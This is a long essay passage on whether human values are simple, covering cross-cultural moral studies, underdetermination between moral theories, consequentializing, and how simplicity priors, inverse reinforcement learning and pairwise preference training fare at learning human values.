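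The largest study of shared values is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of 962 judgments, 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of boldness.

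Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so 13 bits are enough to specify a society's ranking. If societies differed only in their rankings, their moral codes could look very different yet take few extra bits to describe. But real priorities probably depend on the case. A person may put family before property when a child is starving but not when a cousin wants a new boat. The study recorded whether people thought each behaviour good, not how they chose between two of them, so we can't infer from it how long the full rule would be.

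### Intentions, trolleys and forty years of surveys

*Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2016) compares how much people in ten societies care whether a wrongdoer meant to do harm. The researchers told 322 people stories about acts such as theft, violence and poisoning. Eight of the societies were small-scale societies of hunters, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or to other excuses, but the amount varied greatly. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

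The kind of act also made a difference. Hadza people in Tanzania and Himba people in Namibia judged poisoning the water supply to be extremely bad even if it was an accident. Perhaps this reflects circumstances, since everyone's life may depend on one source of water. But a rule that gives intentions a different weight for theft than for poisoning is longer than one that always gives them the same weight. These results suggest some complexity within a single society's judgments as well as differences between societies.

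Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied the trolley cases in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*. On average across countries, 81 per cent accepted sacrificing one person in the switch case, 72 per cent on the looping track and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country, though the percentages varied a good deal. In countries where it is hard to find new friends and partners, people were less willing to sacrifice someone. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice anyone may show others that a person is loyal, which matters more when relationships are hard to replace. A person's circumstances might therefore influence their verdict even when the facts of the case are fixed. The participants volunteered through a website, so they may not represent their countries well.

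Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) found in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, although we might expect values to become more alike as people trade, travel and learn more about one another. They used surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. The divergence was strongest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries increasingly differed from the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Countries with similar incomes also tended to have similar values, so unequal economic growth may be part of the explanation. The study is evidence against convergence in present judgments, but economic change is very different from moral reflection, so it doesn't show whether values would converge if people reflected on them.

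### Shared values and limited reasoning

People with the same values and the same facts might still disagree because nobody can think everything through. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models this mathematically. All agents in the model share the goal of maximizing total welfare over time, with later welfare counting for somewhat less. But each has a limited capacity for reasoning, which it can use for breadth (the number of separate beings and relationships it keeps track of) or depth (the number of steps ahead it works out consequences).

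If b is the breadth, H the depth and B the budget, a simple version of their cost formula is:

b + b × H ≤ B

With a budget of 120, someone who keeps track of 10 beings and relationships can look 11 steps ahead but may overlook people the policy affects. Someone who keeps track of 40 can look only 2 steps ahead and may miss the policy's later effects.

Kanwal and colleagues work through an example about moderating an online network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" through whom extreme opinions reach the moderates. A sanction immediately makes a person less extreme but also causes resentment, which spreads slowly. The table shows the total welfare each policy appears to produce. Numbers closer to zero are better.

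| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Someone who looks two steps ahead would sanction the connector as well, but someone who looks ten steps ahead would not, because by the tenth step the connector's resentment has spread through the network. Too little breadth can cause the same mistake, because an agent who lumps the connector together with the extremists has to treat all three alike and so can't choose the better policy.

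The example shows that disagreement doesn't require different values, and its formula for welfare fits on one line. But Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and didn't test people. The two agents would also agree as soon as the first looked further ahead or read the other's calculations. Limited reasoning therefore explains a quick argument about policy better than it explains a dispute that philosophers have carried on in print for two centuries. It also does little to explain disagreement about the footbridge case, where the consequences are given.

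Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that moral theories are different ways of allocating limited reasoning. In their sketches, which they call caricatures, utilitarians consider many people, contractualists think hard about a few, and virtue ethicists rely on habits they have already learned. But their contractualist also uses a different formula, which judges a policy by how the worst-off person fares. Suppose one policy gives three people 10, 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives each of them 5. The utilitarian prefers the first, because the total is 21 rather than 15. The contractualist prefers the second, because the worst-off person gets 5 rather than 1. No amount of extra reasoning would make them agree, because they disagree about what to maximize.

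### Different people, different values

Philosophers may also have failed to agree because each of them cares about a different simple thing. Let d be the probability that simple values would differ enough between people to prevent agreement. If f × a is again the probability that philosophers would find and accept a short theory when their values are similar, the probability of nonconvergence if values are simple becomes:

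s = d + (1 − d) × (1 − f × a)

When f × a is 0.8, increasing d from 0 to 0.3 raises s from 0.2 to 0.44. Starting from even odds, the probability of complexity then rises to 0.68 instead of 0.83.

It is hard to show that people who disagree have different values. For *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) collected 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. They trained a language model to detect which of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, each comment touched on, and used the results to estimate each user's priorities. They then checked whether users who disagreed about subjects such as Brexit and climate change had less similar priorities than users who agreed.

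Most of their 100 tests favoured the hypothesis of no difference. Only six produced evidence that was more than three times as probable if disagreeing users had less similar values, and five of those concerned discussions of Black Lives Matter, where users' values varied most. When 26 people filled in a questionnaire about their values instead, most results were inconclusive. How often someone mentions security is a crude measure of how much they value it, and many online arguments are about facts, so the study may have missed real differences. But it gives little support to the idea that most everyday disagreement comes from different values.

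To find out whether each person's values are simple, researchers would have to study people one at a time. They could ask someone to judge several hundred cases with the facts fixed, use half of the verdicts to find a short rule, and test the rule on the other half. Repeating some cases in a different order would show how many of the mismatches were due to inconsistency. If a short rule worked well for each person but the rules differed, people's values would be simple but different. If researchers found no short rule that worked well even for one consistent person, that person's values might be complex, or the researchers might have missed a rule.

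The trolley results illustrate why differences between people reveal so little about this. Suppose the averages came from a single population, and that everyone who would push the man off the footbridge would also accept the sacrifice in the other two cases, and everyone who accepted it on the looping track would also throw the ordinary switch. There would then be four kinds of people:

- 19 per cent would refuse in all three cases.
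- 9 per cent would accept only the switch.
- 21 per cent would accept the switch and the looping track.
- 51 per cent would accept all three.

Two bits would be enough to record which kind each person was, but they would not explain why so many people find the looping track worse than the switch, and the footbridge worse still. Nearly all the complexity could lie in the ordering that people share, and comparing people would not reveal it.

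Moral philosophers' own judgments provide some informal evidence that individual people's values are complex. If each philosopher had simple values that differed from their colleagues', each should be able to find a theory that closely fitted their own judgments. Yet many utilitarians admit that pushing the man off the footbridge feels wrong to them, and Sidgwick could not reconcile two principles that both seemed self-evident to him. Differences between philosophers can't explain these conflicts, because each occurs within one person's judgments.

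## Underdetermination: when several moral theories fit the same judgments

An unbiased person who knows all the relevant facts might still be unable to tell which moral theory describes their values, because their judgments fit several theories equally well. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine made this problem, underdetermination, famous in the philosophy of science. In ethics, the evidence consists mostly of case verdicts, and it can fail to single out a theory for different reasons:

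- People may have judged too few cases, or only cases on which the theories agree.
- The theories may agree about every possible case and differ only in their reasons.
- There may be no fact of the matter, because nothing makes one of the theories correct.

Judging more cases can help when there are too few verdicts to tell moral theories apart, but not when the theories agree on every case or when there is no fact to uncover.

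### Fitting a curve to moral judgments

Choosing a moral theory is a bit like drawing a curve through measurements. Suppose a scientist measures y at three points and finds that it is 1 when x is 1, 2 when x is 2, and 3 when x is 3. A straight line fits perfectly:

y = x

So does this curve, because the part in brackets is zero at all three points:

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The two curves stay close together between the measured points, giving 2.5 and about 2.1 at x = 2.5, but at x = 10 they give 10 and 514. A fourth measurement at x = 4 would rule out at least one of them, but infinitely many other curves would still fit all four points. The original two fit the first three measurements equally well, though most people would choose the straight line because it is simpler.

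Total and average utilitarianism are like these two curves. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, and average utilitarians want the greatest amount per person. If N is the number of people:

average = total / N

Total utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. If that number is the same under every option, dividing by it doesn't change which option ranks first. Even a million judgments about how to share medicine among the same hundred people would therefore not distinguish the two theories. They can disagree only when a choice affects how many people exist.

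| Choice | Total | Average | Which option each theory favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 100 people from level 5 to level 6, or do nothing | 600 or 500 | 6 or 5 | Both favour raising them |
| With 100 people at level 5, give one unit to each of ten people, or to only one | 510 or 501 | 5.10 or 5.01 | Both favour helping ten |
| Have 10 billion people at level 80, or a trillion at level 1 | 800 billion or 1 trillion | 80 or 1 | Total favours the trillion, average the 10 billion |
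| Leave a million people at level −10, or add another million at level −8 | −10 million or −18 million | −10 or −9 | Total favours adding nobody, average favours adding them |

Total utilitarians prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, happier one, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Average utilitarians avoid it, but they have to approve of creating a million miserable people as long as those people are slightly less miserable than everyone else. Many philosophers find both results unacceptable. If we trust these reactions, both theories fit the evidence poorly, and the problem is not underdetermination. But we may doubt that anyone can picture a trillion lives well enough to judge them. If we set the remote cases aside, we can't choose between the theories using the familiar ones.

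Moral judgments may contain errors. Beckstead (2013), in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, argued that we should trust moral intuitions less, and that we should judge a theory by whole classes of judgments it gets right or wrong rather than reject it over a few counterexamples. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics*, he compares intuitions to noisy data and holds that the more error we expect in them, the more we should rely on our prior.

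For example, suppose a long theory matches 20 verdicts, and a theory ten bits shorter matches all but three of them. Let e be the chance that any one verdict is mistaken, with errors independent of each other. The verdicts then favour the long theory by:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − e) / e)³

Suppose one moral theory takes ten more bits to state than another but fits three more verdicts. A simplicity prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit favours the shorter theory by 1,024 to 1. If 5 per cent of verdicts are mistaken, the likelihood ratio favours the longer theory by 6,859 to 1, so it is about 7 times as probable as the shorter one overall. If 20 per cent are mistaken, the ratio is only 64 to 1, and the shorter theory is 16 times as probable. Two philosophers who share every verdict and the same prior could therefore accept different theories because one of them trusts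 the verdicts more.

### Rewriting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

More verdicts would not help us choose between two theories that agreed on every possible case, and philosophers have a method for constructing such pairs. The method, called consequentializing, rewrites a theory as a ranking of outcomes, so that an act is right if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. James Dreier's recipe, quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), is to take whatever the original theory treats as relevant about an act and include it in the act's consequences. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for any plausible theory.

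The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could break one of his own promises to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Most people think he should keep his promise, other things being equal. The table shows three attempts to rank the outcomes so that keeping it is the right choice. The scores are made up for illustration.

| What the ranking counts | Abe breaks his promise | Abe keeps his promise | Result |
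|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure, which is equal either way | 0 | 0 | Either is right |
| Minus 10 for each broken promise | −10 | −20 | Abe should break it |
| The same, but Abe's own promise counts three times as much | −30 | −20 | Abe should keep it |

The last ranking gives the right verdict, but only from Abe's point of view. A bystander has no reason to give Abe's promise extra weight. Consequentialists who use such rankings say that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises. Under this ranking, he should still break his promise if doing so would prevent four others from being broken. To match a rule with no exceptions, the ranking would have to place every outcome in which Abe breaks a promise below every outcome in which he doesn't.

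The ranking became more complicated even though the verdict it had to match stayed the same. It now has to specify what a promise is, whose promise it is and how much more Abe's own promises matter than other people's. The instruction to bring about the best outcome is as short as before because the word "best" contains all this detail.

Rewriting a theory therefore hardly changes its description length. Let R be a program that takes any set of options and picks out the right ones, and let C be a program that ranks outcomes. Where the rewriting works, we can build C from R by running R on two outcomes at a time and ranking the right one higher. We can build R from C by choosing whatever ranks highest. Each conversion needs only a short piece of extra code, so for some constant c:

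|K(R) − K(C)| ≤ c

A complex rule can't become simple in this way.

The method also works in other directions. A Kantian could accept all of a utilitarian's verdicts by claiming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. A religious believer could do the same by claiming that God wills us to produce the most pleasure. The believer and the utilitarian would then agree about every act. But if the believer became convinced that God wanted people to torture children, the believer would have to accept that doing so was right, and the utilitarian would not.

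Philosophers disagree about whether two theories that fit the same judgments are really different. Dreier thinks they are two ways of writing the same thing, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, so a theory that explains the wrongness by the badness gets the explanation backwards. Portmore's view implies the opposite order of explanation, since he thinks that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others.

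Judgments about what people ought to prefer might help settle this dispute, though verdicts about acts can't. A theory might imply that a mother should turn her daughter in to the police, yet many of us would still think she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. Someone who ranks outcomes by what a person ought to prefer can't accept both judgments, while a believer in duties can. Two theories that fit our verdicts about acts equally well may therefore differ in how well they fit our other moral judgments.

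### Theories that cannot be rewritten

Brown argues that some theories can't be consequentialized. He takes consequentialism to require a single ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, with the right acts being exactly those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same ones are right for both.
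- No dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong in some choice, the wrong one is never right in any choice where the other is available.

The rule about Abe's promise isn't agent-neutral, because Abe ought to choose the world in which he keeps his promise, while Bert ought to choose the one in which Bert keeps his. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights allows moral dilemmas if people sometimes can't avoid violating someone's rights.

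Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best option. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, an act needs 96 to be right, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When they produce 100, 80 and 60, an act needs only 80, so 100 and 80 are both right. No single ranking fits both choices, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to rank equally.

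Consequentializers have replies to some of this. Portmore gives each person their own ranking, though Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximize. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that a consequentialist can accept rules like Abe's without giving people different rankings. Dreier thinks theories that allow dilemmas are implausible, and so not worth rewriting. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every option is wrong because another outranks it.

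We can infer little about how complex a theory is from whether it can be consequentialized. Satisficing utilitarianism can't be rewritten as a single ranking, but a program for it would be only slightly longer than one for ordinary utilitarianism, since it needs little more than the 80 per cent threshold.

### Disputes about words

How far consequentializing can go depends partly on what we decide to call consequentialism, which may be only a question about a word. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers discusses William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel clinging to it keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people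 see that there are two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He suggests testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether there is still something relevant to disagree about. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes to be true. One person thinks any false statement is a lie, so he says Sue lied, but his friend says she didn't. If they agree about what Sue did and how bad it was, they have no disagreement left once they stop using the word "lie".

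Many moral disputes would pass this test. Two people who disagree about the death penalty could stop using the word "wrong" and still disagree about whether to execute a prisoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which moral convictions are attitudes such as desires, and people disagree morally when their desires can't all be satisfied. If one person wants the prisoner to live and another wants him to die, they can't both get what they want, whatever words they use.

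A philosopher who accepts Ross's duties and one who has rewritten those duties as a ranking of outcomes might choose different labels in a survey, even if they would act identically in every situation. Without those labels, they could still disagree about why it is wrong to break a promise, but not about whether to break one. Some of the nearly even split between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics may therefore come from disagreements that make no difference to what anyone should do. This can't explain why philosophers disagree about eating meat, because that disagreement is about what to do.

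### Where reflection ends depends on where it starts

We have mostly been fitting theories to people's present judgments. If human values are instead what people would endorse after reflection, there may be no fact about which theory is correct, because reflection could lead to more than one result.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that draws on a well-known argument of Peter Singer's. Someone believes three things:

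- It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

These three beliefs can't all be true, but giving up any one of them removes the conflict. Someone who gives up the belief about the drowning child is left with an undemanding morality, and someone who gives up the belief about buying the suit is left with a very demanding one. Someone who gives up the belief that the cases are alike keeps both verdicts but needs a longer theory to explain the difference. All three people could reach reflective equilibrium.

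People who start with identical verdicts can also end up apart because they care more or less about simplicity. Imagine that Nina and Omar are choosing between a 100-bit rule that gets five of their shared verdicts wrong and a 200-bit rule that gets none wrong. They both pick the rule with the lower cost:

cost = length of the rule + penalty × number of verdicts it gets wrong

Nina's penalty is 10 bits for each verdict a rule doesn't fit, so the short rule totals 150 bits and the long one 200. Omar's penalty is 30 bits, so the short rule totals 250 and the long one still totals 200. Nina chooses the short rule and decides that the five verdicts it doesn't fit were mistakes, while Omar keeps those verdicts and chooses the long rule. Each rule now fits everything its holder believes, so neither person has a conflict left to resolve.

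In the 2011 exchange, one of Wei Dai's critics predicted that if they could both repeatedly modify their own minds, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his own. He thought they could therefore end up with very different values. Dai agreed, and added that ordinary thinking could have the same effect if people started with different intuitions, especially about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions.

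Carlsmith raises a more general problem for the idea that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. Suppose a certain novel turns most altruists who read it into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. Does ideal reflection include reading the novel? An altruist might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but would think it insightful afterward.

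Ideal reflection is hard to define. Giving people all the information may not be enough, because facts alone may not settle how to weigh one intuition against another, and people might reach different conclusions if they learned the same facts in a different order. If each person instead uses the method of reflection they favour now, they may be torn between several methods or regret their choice later. Letting them use the method they would favour after ideal reflection is circular. It also rules out very little, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

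Carlsmith accepts that many different methods of reflection might still lead to much the same values. Even if they didn't, the results might have a lot in common. For example, hardly any of the people you could become through reflection would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so we can say that doing so would be a mistake for you. Many useful ideas also have vague boundaries. Some men are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs a man must have to count as bald.

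This is a good reply to someone who fears that reflection could justify anything. But it doesn't help us choose between serious moral theories, since total and average utilitarians would both decline the bricks. Nobody has reflected for long enough, or in enough different ways, to show whether people would converge. If they wouldn't, the values they would endorse after reflection have no single description length. In the example above, the length is 100 bits for Nina and 200 for Omar.

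### What underdetermination predicts

Underdetermination can keep philosophers arguing even if human values are simple. Total and average utilitarianism can both be stated briefly, yet verdicts about familiar cases may never distinguish them. But a shortage of verdicts is more likely if values are complex. Each yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit of information, so n verdicts can distinguish at most 2^n theories. There are about 2^51 programs of up to 50 bits, so 51 well-chosen and reliable verdicts might be enough to identify one of them. Identifying one program of up to a million bits would take about a million verdicts.

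This gives the argument from disagreement a little support. Suppose people's judgments are certain not to single out one theory if values are complex, and 80 per cent likely not to if values are simple. If philosophers agree exactly when the judgments single out one theory, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and their disagreement would raise the probability of complexity from 50 to 56 per cent.

Verdicts alone can never rule out every longer theory, because someone can always add an exception for a case nobody has judged. Choosing a theory therefore requires some preference for simplicity. In science, researchers can check whether simple theories have made better predictions. Carlsmith asks why the same preference should apply to values if there is no independent truth to check them against.

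If every philosopher shared Nina's penalty of 10 bits, they might all settle on the 100-bit rule. Their agreement would come from their shared preference for simplicity, though it could be mistaken for evidence that human values are simple. Similarly, Ross's list of duties is longer partly because he cared less about simplicity, so its length does not by itself show that human values are complex.

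To reduce the influence of taste, we can ask how large the penalty per wrong verdict must be before the longer rule scores better. Nina and Omar's short rule saves 100 bits and gets five verdicts wrong, so the longer rule scores better once the penalty exceeds 20 bits. Reasonable people could choose either rule. If the short rule got only one verdict wrong, the penalty would have to exceed 100 bits. Nina and Omar would then both choose the short rule despite their different tastes, and its success would be much better evidence that their values are simple.

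## What a simplicity prior can and cannot do in value learning

Nina and Omar each added a penalty, in bits, for every verdict their rule got wrong. A machine that learns values from examples also needs a way to choose between rules, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of verdicts. One way is a simplicity prior, which favours shorter rules. Moral disagreement can seem like a reason not to use one. If philosophers have failed to find a short moral theory because human values are complex, a simplicity prior seems to bias the learner towards the wrong answer from the start.

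### How the penalty works

Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis that takes k bits to write down starts with this weight:

weight ≈ 2^−k

Each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior probability, so a 20-bit rule starts at about one in a million and a 30-bit rule at about one in a billion. Some penalty like this is hard to avoid, because there are infinitely many possible rules and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Nearly all of the long rules must therefore start with a very low probability.

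A simplicity prior gives every rule some probability, so enough evidence can still establish a long one. Suppose an 8,000-bit rule describes people's present judgments correctly, and a 1,000-bit rule gets one case in 20 wrong. The prior favours the short rule by 2^7000 to 1. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the verdicts the learner hears are mistaken. When the two rules disagree about a case, the verdict multiplies the odds by 19, or about 4.2 bits, in favour of the rule it matches. Because some verdicts are mistaken, the long rule gains only about 3.8 bits per disagreement on average. The learner therefore needs about 1,830 such cases, or roughly 36,600 cases in all, to cancel the short rule's initial advantage.

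If the learner already has a good model of the world, k is only the conditional description length.

### How many examples are enough

A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples a learner needs before we can trust a rule that fits them all. Let ε be the acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ the acceptable risk that an unlucky set of examples misleads the learner.

1. Take one bad rule, meaning one that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it matches m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
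2. There are at most 2^k rules of k bits. The chance that any bad one among them matches all the examples is therefore less than 2^k × e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives the number of examples:

m ≥ (1/ε)(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

If ε and δ are both 0.05, a 1,000-bit rule needs about 13,900 examples and an 8,000-bit rule about 111,000. Each extra bit adds about 14 examples, so complex values are slower to learn, but the number of examples grows only in proportion to the length of the rule.

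The calculation relies on there being few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck. It doesn't assume that the correct rule is short. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, with an argument from learning theory that likewise doesn't assume the truth is simple. If human values are complex, no short rule will fit and the learner will have to try longer ones.

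The result assumes that the verdicts contain no mistakes and, above all, that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose one case in 10,000 resembles the footbridge. A random set of 13,900 examples has a 25 per cent chance of containing no such case, and the learner may then settle on a rule under which it always pushes the man. That rule is well within the permitted error rate. But if the machine later works somewhere such cases are common, the guarantee no longer applies. ε also counts all errors equally, so killing someone counts the same as choosing the wrong colour of paint.

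### Dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward

A machine may also have to infer values from what people do, and people often fail to do what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a simplicity prior alone cannot solve this problem.

They describe a person with two components. The reward, R, gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and weakness of will. The behaviour, π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward fit the behaviour if:

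p(R) = π

Even in the easiest case, where the machine already knows the human's policy π completely, it can't work out the reward R. Any reward is consistent with π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Suppose Ada can choose only cake or fruit. When she orders lunch a day ahead she chooses fruit, but when she is standing at the counter she chooses cake. All five of these descriptions predict exactly what she does:

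| What Ada wants | How she chooses | What a machine serving that want would bring her at the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit +1, cake −1 | Higher score when ordering ahead, lower score at the counter | Fruit |
| Nothing: every option scores 0 | Follows her habits whatever the scores | Either |
| +1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for the alternative | Always the higher score | Cake |
| −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for the alternative | Always the lower score | Fruit |
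| Fruit −1, cake +1 | Lower score when ordering ahead, higher score at the counter | Cake |

Most people would probably choose the first description, in which Ada wants to eat well and gives in to temptation. In the middle three, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, Ada either wants nothing, is perfectly rational, or is perfectly irrational. The last description reverses both the reward and the planner of the first. It isn't absurd, since Ada might love cake and order fruit in advance only because her colleagues can see the order.

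Watching Ada for longer won't help, because all five descriptions agree about everything she will ever do. The machine could also make serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall possible under any reward and any course of action.

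### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

We might hope that the degenerate pairs are contrived and therefore long. They are in fact about as short as any pair that fits:

1. Start with the shortest planner and reward that fit the behaviour.
2. Run the planner on the reward. This produces π.
3. Add a few lines of code that turn π into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and do π".

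So for some small constant c:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair that fits) + c

The reversed pair is also about as short as the original, because it adds only two minus signs. In Ada's case, the first and last descriptions are the same length.

If the reasonable pair takes 100 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, the prior favours the degenerate pair by 2^100 to 1. When the learner was choosing between rules of 1,000 and 8,000 bits, enough verdicts could overcome the penalty, but these two pairs predict the same behaviour, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds never change.

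Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity, but counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple doesn't remove it either, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible and "choose the highest score" is a very short planner.

The proof doesn't show that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and the paper's argument for that is less formal. A reasonable pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes, and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an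 argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from mistakes. They call this indicative but not a proof. This is another argument from a failed search, and it has the same weakness as the earlier one.

Critics have objected that the same reasoning would make physics impossible. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, which also have degenerate versions, such as a universe that begins empty and has a single law listing everything that will ever happen. If Occam's razor is good enough for physics despite this, it may be good enough for preferences too. They also point out that the reasonable pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, since human behaviour is complicated however we describe it.

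This is a good objection to the claim that the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones, but it has less force against the reversed pair. Predicting what Ada will do requires only π, but helping her requires R. A machine that mistakes −R for R will predict her perfectly and work against everything she wants. Even if the reasonable pair were the shortest, being two or three bits shorter than the reversed pair would be a poor reason to trust it.

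### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, in addition to a preference for simplicity. One such assumption might be that what Ada says after calm thought is better evidence of her wants than what she does when she is hungry. This assumption would favour the first description in the table. But watching Ada can't establish it, because saying "I wish I ate more fruit" is also behaviour, and some planner would make her say it whatever she wanted.

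Looking inside the person might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, matching his bet. She may want to win his money or, conversely, to flatter him by letting him win. If she judges the game by the cards, she expects to win, so calling makes sense if she wants money. If she judges by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, so calling makes sense if she wants him to win. Someone could tell which it was by reading her reasoning, but only if they knew which parts of her brain represented the cards, Bob's manner and her chance of winning.

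*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a theory of how people plan. It came close to the maximum score on an existing test involving irrational behaviour, and also did well on simulated robot tasks. The method requires people to behave in the same kinds of ways during training and use. It also requires someone to know the rewards in the training examples. An experimenter who sets the task knows them, but nobody has a dataset that pairs people's behaviour with a correct statement of their values. Anyone who made one would have to decide which behaviour counted as a mistake, and the model would learn those decisions.

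Most methods instead assume a particular planner, often one that chooses better options more frequently but sometimes errs at random. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far people can depart from the standard assumptions before a machine draws the wrong conclusions. They expect every such assumption to be somewhat wrong in practice. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, an earlier result by Skalse and Abate shows that assuming random errors reliably identifies the best behaviour only for people who choose the best option more often than any other. Under the first description of Ada, she never chooses the best option at the counter, so the machine would conclude that she wants cake there.

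Even when we know the right planner, the reward can remain uncertain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that always fits a person's behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This reward mixes the value of an action with the value of what it leads to. If someone regularly goes to the dentist, the formula gives dental visits a high reward, although the person may hate them and only want healthy teeth. A machine using this reward would keep booking appointments even if a pill could prevent tooth decay. Experiments that change people's circumstances can help with this ambiguity, but not with the ambiguity in Ada's case.

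People may also still be discovering what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries various kinds of film before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. If we assume only that the person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, a machine can do well by copying their latest choice, but it can't reliably learn how much they like comedies compared with documentaries. It can learn this if the person keeps choosing every kind of film at a rate that depends on how much they like it. How much a machine can learn depends on what it assumes about the person's mistakes.

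### Pooling the judgments of people who disagree

Companies that train chatbots often show people two responses, ask which is better, and combine everyone's answers into one set of scores. If people have different values, one option can score higher than another that most people prefer.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The average scores are:

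- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins, although 60 per cent of people prefer A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training on comparisons ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. The training assumes that each response has a single score u, and that people choose A over B with probability:

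e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

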